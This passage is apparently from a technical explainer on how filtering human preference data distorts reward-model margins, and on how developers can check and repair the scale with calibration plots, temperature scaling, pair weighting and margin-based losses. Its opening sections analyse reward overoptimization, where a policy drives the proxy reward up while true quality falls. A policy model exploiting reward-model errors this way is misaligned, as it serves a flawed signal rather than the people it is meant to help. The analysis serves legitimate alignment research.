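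Overoptimization has occurred in experiments where the reward model's scale should matter little or not at all. It occurred under best-of-n, which ignores the scale, and in reinforcement learning without a penalty, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected rescaling to have little or no effect. It also occurred with GRPO, which divides the scale out. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B with unshaped rewards, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% while the reward kept rising.

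Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, isolate errors in order mathematically. They assume that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward model's scores have the same distribution but may go to the wrong responses. The divergence then depends only on λ, and any loss comes from the order. Their formula gives these win rates against the reference policy:

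| Divergence (nats) | Correct order | Worst half in reverse order | Best half in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.48 | 77% | 75% | 63% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Reversing the order of the best half of responses makes quality rise and then fall during optimization, even with no error in scale, while reversing the worst half does almost no harm. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the best responses. Its theorem shows only that such errors are sufficient to cause overoptimization, because its assumptions exclude errors of scale.

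The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated rewards equal to true utility plus an independent error, and selected the sample with the highest reward from up to 65,536 samples. With normally distributed errors, true utility kept rising as the number of samples grew. When extremely large errors were frequent enough, true utility never rose significantly above zero. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant would not change either result.

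But scale and order also interact, because a larger scale makes the policy follow a wrong ordering more strongly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, each of which shifts the policy. Suppose A is better than B by a true margin of 1, but the reward model gives B an extra 1.5 for its length. The fitted margin is then −0.5, and a policy that started with an even split produces A 38% of the time after optimization with λ = 1. Tripling the scale lowers this to 18%.

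A filter can also make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order if it changes the weight of one feature more than another. Suppose judges give correctness a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1. A response that is 1 unit more correct and 1.5 units less polite than another is then better by 0.5. Now suppose a developer drops the obvious pairs, including nearly all those that differ in correctness. The remaining data measure the correctness weight poorly, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it to 0.5. If the politeness weight stays at 1, the fitted margin becomes −1. Best-of-n selection would choose the wrong response, and no choice of λ would correct the order.

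## How can the scale be checked and repaired?

A developer can check a reward model's scale by comparing its margins with people's votes on pairs set aside at random before filtering. If the held-out pairs go through the same filter as the training pairs, inflated margins can look correct. This happens, for example, when a developer keeps only the unanimous pairs from both sets.

### Plotting margins against votes

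For each held-out pair, the developer calls the higher-scoring response the favourite, so every predicted margin is positive. The developer then groups the pairs by predicted margin, calculates the favourite's share of the votes in each group, and converts that share to log-odds. If the scale is correct, these observed log-odds match the predicted margins.

The table shows the observed log-odds in four situations, with the favourite's share of the votes in brackets. In the "random answers" column, the model predicts the margins that fully attentive judges would produce. In the "normal noise" column, its scale is correct for near-tied pairs.

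| Predicted margin | Correct scale | Margins doubled | 10% random answers | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.9 (71%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| 2 | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) | 1.7 (84%) | 2.1 (89%) |
| 3 | 3.0 (95%) | 1.5 (82%) | 2.3 (91%) | 3.5 (97%) |
| 4 | 4.0 (98%) | 2.0 (88%) | 2.6 (93%) | 5.1 (99.4%) |

If the scale is uniformly stretched, a plot of observed against predicted log-odds is a straight line with a slope below 1. Random answers make the line flatten towards a ceiling, and normally distributed noise makes it bend upwards.

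Pairs with wide predicted margins distinguish these shapes best. Of 1,000 votes at a predicted margin of 4, about 18 go against the favourite if the scale is correct, 66 if a tenth of the answers are random, and 6 if the noise is normally distributed. At a predicted margin of 1, the figures are 269, 292 and 265, and chance alone could explain the differences. A held-out sample with few wide-margin pairs would therefore not reveal the ceiling caused by random answers or the upward bend caused by normal noise.

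A check of the scale is invalid if the developer uses the votes to decide which response counts as the favourite. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* stored the preferred item second in every pair, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. If a developer grouped such pairs by the predicted margin of the recorded winner, the winner would have 100% of the votes in every group.

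Even without stretching, the line can be too shallow if pairs with the same predicted margin have different true margins. Suppose a group of pairs has a predicted margin of 2, but half have a true margin of 1 and half have one of 3. The predicted margin is right on average, yet the favourite gets only 84% of the votes, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.7. Repeated votes on the same pair can reveal this variation, because two judges would agree on 76% of these pairs, compared with 73% if every pair split 84 to 16.

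Two votes per pair are enough for this purpose. In the same example, collecting two votes on each of 500 pairs, instead of one on each of 1,000, raises the variance of the estimated favourite's share by only 9%. Collecting ten votes on each of 100 pairs would raise it by 83%.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) found that most existing datasets lack enough ratings per pair to estimate preference probabilities, and it generated labels with a Gemini model instead. Such labels can be used to check whether a reward model matches Gemini, but whether it matches human judges has to be checked separately.

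Errors in different subjects can also cancel out when a developer pools the subjects. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast that puts the chance of rain at 30% in two situations. If it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the forecast looks right on average. For a reward model, it makes sense to draw separate plots for coding, poetry and other subjects, and for the kinds of pair that the filter removed.

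### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every margin by one positive number, T, so the predicted preference becomes σ(margin / T). The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-out votes. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies this method to systems that combine crowd workers' labels and prefers it to more flexible corrections. Fitting only one number reduces the risk of overfitting a small sample, and dividing by it keeps the predictions in the same order.

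The method repairs uniform stretching exactly. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which three independent annotators agree, setting T to 3 restores every margin. The method also comes close when the stretching is nearly uniform. For example, dropping ties under Rao and Kupper's model with t = 2 stretches true margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 by different amounts, and dividing the stretched margins by 1.25 brings each to within about 6% of its true value.

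Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, some with the recorded labels and others with softened labels that gave the winner a probability of about 96% on average. Softening shrank the average margin by 10 to 18%, depending on how they distributed the softening across pairs. They then fitted a temperature for each model on 11,026 pairs and tested it on 11,535 others. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the average test loss was between 0.513 and 0.515 for all four kinds of label, so fitting a temperature removed nearly all the effect of the different scales. Because the fitting and test pairs came from the same sources, the experiment does not show whether a temperature fitted on filtered pairs also works on unfiltered ones.

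Fitting a temperature T on held-out pairs often won't repair the scale. If those pairs passed the unanimity filter, the best T is 1, because the tripled margins match the filtered votes. Majority labels also distort the fit. If 73% of judges prefer A, the majority of five judges prefers A 88% of the time, so a temperature fitted on those majority labels would roughly double a correct margin.

A single temperature also can't repair a ceiling. In the earlier example with 10% random answers, a model trained without the obvious pairs gives moderate pairs a margin of 0.89 and obvious pairs a margin of 4.4, while the log-odds of the votes are 0.89 and 2.8. On an unfiltered sample with equal numbers of both, the best temperature is about 1.4. This lowers the margin for obvious pairs to 3.1, but it also lowers the margin for moderate pairs from the correct 0.89 to 0.61.

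A developer could replace the single number with a fitted curve that levels off. This would give the right probabilities, but the corrected margins would no longer be differences between scores. For example, with the same random answers, attentive margins of 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C each become 1.7. These add up to 3.4, but the margin of 4 for A over C becomes 2.6. Reinforcement learning needs one score per response, so the curve is useful for predicting votes but not as a reward.

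Using a separate temperature for each group avoids this problem if each prompt belongs to only one group. If a filter tripled the margins on coding prompts and left those on poetry prompts unchanged, the developer could divide the coding scores by 3. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) extends the idea to differences in annotators' values. Its method learns a temperature for each group of values along with the reward model, and averages the temperatures when an annotation reflects several groups.

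### Weighting the pairs that remain

Inverse-probability weighting restores the original comparison distribution by weighting each pair in inverse proportion to its chance of being kept, instead of adjusting the margins afterwards. Horvitz and Thompson introduced the method in survey sampling in 1952, according to *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026).

Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 pairs are obvious. To save on labelling, a developer collects votes on a random 5% of the obvious pairs (250) and on all 5,000 others. If each of those 250 pairs gets a weight of 20 and every other pair a weight of 1, the obvious pairs again make up half the total weight.

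This matters when judges depart from the logistic curve. With the careless judges above, the model multiplies attentive margins by 0.61 when the obvious pairs are included and by 0.89 when they are dropped. Keeping 5% of the obvious pairs without weighting them gives a factor of 0.84. Weighting them brings the factor back to 0.61 on average.

The cost is extra variance, because a few votes count so heavily. Statisticians summarise it with the effective sample size:

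(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size is only 952 when the developer keeps 5% of the obvious pairs and counts each 20 times, although 5,250 pairs are labelled. Keeping 20% of the obvious pairs and counting each five times would raise it to 3,333 out of 6,000. If the judges follow the logistic curve, a filter that ignores the labels needs no weights, and weighting only adds noise. With true margins of 1 for the ordinary pairs and 4 for the obvious ones, weighting the 5% sample increases the standard error of the scale from 0.03 to 0.07.

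More uneven weights can leave almost no usable data. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) used weights and stored responses to estimate how well the best of N responses would do. As N rose from 1 to 256, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts to about 25.

Reweighting the remaining pairs cannot correct for the loss of a kind of pair that the filter always removes. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), which weights shortlisted job applicants by the inverse of their chance of selection, notes that the estimates are unbiased only if the selection includes some noise. A fixed threshold on a reward gap has no such noise. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* describes alternative weights that restrict the estimate to cases with a reasonable chance of selection. For a reward model, such an estimate would not cover the obvious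 pairs.

Weighting also requires accurate estimates of each pair's chance of being kept. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how faithful a model's written reasoning was on the problems it had answered correctly, then weighted the results to represent all problems. It estimated each problem's chance of a correct answer from the number of steps. The true faithfulness rate over all problems was 50.7%, and the weighted estimate was 56.4%. Weighting removed only 23% of the original error. If a developer estimates a pair's chance of being kept from its length, but the filter selects pairs on some other basis, weighting could likewise leave most of the error in place.

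If the filter used the label, votes for A and votes for B need separate weights. In the earlier notation, each vote for A must count 1 / k_A times and each vote for B must count 1 / k_B times. For example, if the developer kept every vote for A and half the votes for B, counting each remaining vote for B twice removes the offset.

These chances are hard to estimate in practice. If a rule keeps only strong grades, the developer needs the discarded labels to know how often votes for each response carried a weak grade. A developer who still has those labels can put them back into the data instead.

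### Losses that require a margin

Some developers change the loss instead of the data, often to use grades of preference strength. For example, Meta's margin loss for Llama 2 is −log σ(m − r), where m is the winner's score minus the loser's and r is a required margin.

Suppose r is 1 for every vote and 80% of judges prefer A. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gives A a margin of 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. The margin loss gives 2.15, which would normally mean that 90% of judges prefer A. More generally, if m is the fitted margin for the majority's choice,

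true margin = m − log((1 + e^(m + r)) / (e^m + e^r)).

With r = 1, very small margins grow by 86%, and large ones grow by at most 1. A developer who knows r can use the formula to convert a fitted margin back into log-odds, but the results, like those from the fitted curve, will not generally be differences between scores.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss, −g log σ(m), which multiplies the logarithm by the annotator's grade instead of subtracting the grade inside it as a margin. The grade g is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They compare this to showing the model the strong preferences more often. If a model already favours the right response by 1 and the annotator called it "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They argue that a margin loss that high could push the model away from a correct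 prediction. If the model favours the wrong response by 3 and the grade is the same, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15.

The scaled loss is also not neutral about scale, because votes for the better response tend to carry stronger grades. Suppose judges perceive the true margin plus logistic noise, and give grade 1 to perceived differences below 1, grade 2 to those between 1 and 2, and grade 3 to anything larger. The best-fitting margins are then:

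| True margin | Ordinary loss | Scaled loss | Margin loss with r = 1, 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

A temperature of 1.2 would repair the scaled loss almost completely. The margin loss stretches the first margin by a factor of 2.7 and the second by 1.9, so no single temperature would correct both.

In terms of accuracy, the scaled loss came out ahead in Wang and colleagues' tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

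| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from the language model | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Trained from a helpfulness-rating model | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

RewardBench itself was used to choose among saved versions of each model, so differences of about a point deserve some caution. The advantage also did not clearly carry over to DPO, whose three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

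Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two graded losses with three language models and two datasets. The scaled loss was more accurate in five of the six combinations on RewardBench, but the margin loss was more accurate in four of the six on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. Their ordinal method, which learns the thresholds between grades, was more accurate than both in three of the six combinations on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench. It also worked well when annotators used the grades differently. Even with every label shifted by one grade, its average on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, because the thresholds could adjust to the shift. Neither graded loss has adjustable thresholds.

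### Margins that adapt to each pair

Newer methods set the required margin separately for each pair. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask an annotator which of two preferences is stronger. The loss then requires the stronger pair's margin to exceed the weaker pair's current margin. They tested this with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, deriving the answers from UltraFeedback's ratings. They used a larger reward model to measure win rates against ordinary DPO.

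| Required margin | Accuracy | Correlation with rating gaps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| The rating gap | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| None, loss scaled by the rating gap | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| A weaker pair's margin, random matching | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |
| A weaker pair's margin, every pair used equally | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |

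The version with random matching had the best win rate and the most realistic relative margins. But a correlation does not change when every margin doubles, so it can't show whether the scale is right. Without limits, the required margins grew until training became unstable, so Chittepu and colleagues had to cap them. The fitted scale probably depends partly on the cap they chose.

The jump to 80% accuracy seems to come from the mix of pairs. Using every pair equally gives weak preferences more influence than random matching does. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength judgments with random ones, accuracy rose slightly.

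*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named *CHARM*, is a method for role-playing chatbots that uses the reward model itself to set the required margin. The model can still generate text, and this margin is the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in ranking role-play preferences.

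The effect of this required margin on the scale is easy to undo because the margin changes sign if the judge picks the other response. If 73% of judges prefer A, the true log-odds are about 1, so a required margin of 2 in A's favour makes the fitted margin about 3. Subtracting the required margin recovers the true log-odds. This works for every pair because the loss is an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on each response's score minus its log-probability. A developer who uses the raw scores as rewards would reward likely text as well as preferred text.

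Adaptive margins can make the fitted margins smaller. Lin and colleagues also tested APLOT, which adapts the margin to the similarity of the two responses and the difference between their rewards. Its fitted margins averaged between 1.2 and 1.3, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for the ordinary loss. After temperature scaling, its test loss was still higher (0.529 against 0.514), and its accuracy was a point lower.

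### Matching the repair to the filter

The right repair depends on how the filter distorted the margins and on which labels the developer still has.

| What the developer did | Suitable repair |
|---|---|
| Dropped obvious pairs without using labels, and judges follow the logistic curve | None, apart from collecting enough data |
| Dropped obvious pairs without using labels, and judges depart from the curve | Label a random share of the dropped pairs and weight them |
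| Kept only unanimous pairs | Divide by the number of annotators, or fit a temperature on unfiltered votes |
| Trained on majority labels | Train on all the individual votes |
| Dropped ties | Fit a model of ties, or a temperature on votes that force a choice |
| Kept only strong grades | Restore the weak grades |
| Kept only pairs with a low signed gap | Restore the missing pairs |
| Paired the best response with the worst | Add human votes on ordinary pairs; a temperature corrects only the overall size |
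| Let the current model choose pairs | Use fresh second labels, a suitable penalty or a bootstrap |

Dividing by the number of annotators works only if they voted independently and had similar preferences. If they discussed the pairs or shared habits, unanimity is weaker evidence about the true margin, and the developer should fit the temperature instead.

A developer can skip these repairs if only the order of responses matters and the filter did not change that order. Only the order matters when a single reward model picks the best of several responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, retuning the penalty weight has the same effect as applying a temperature, but neither can correct a wrong order.
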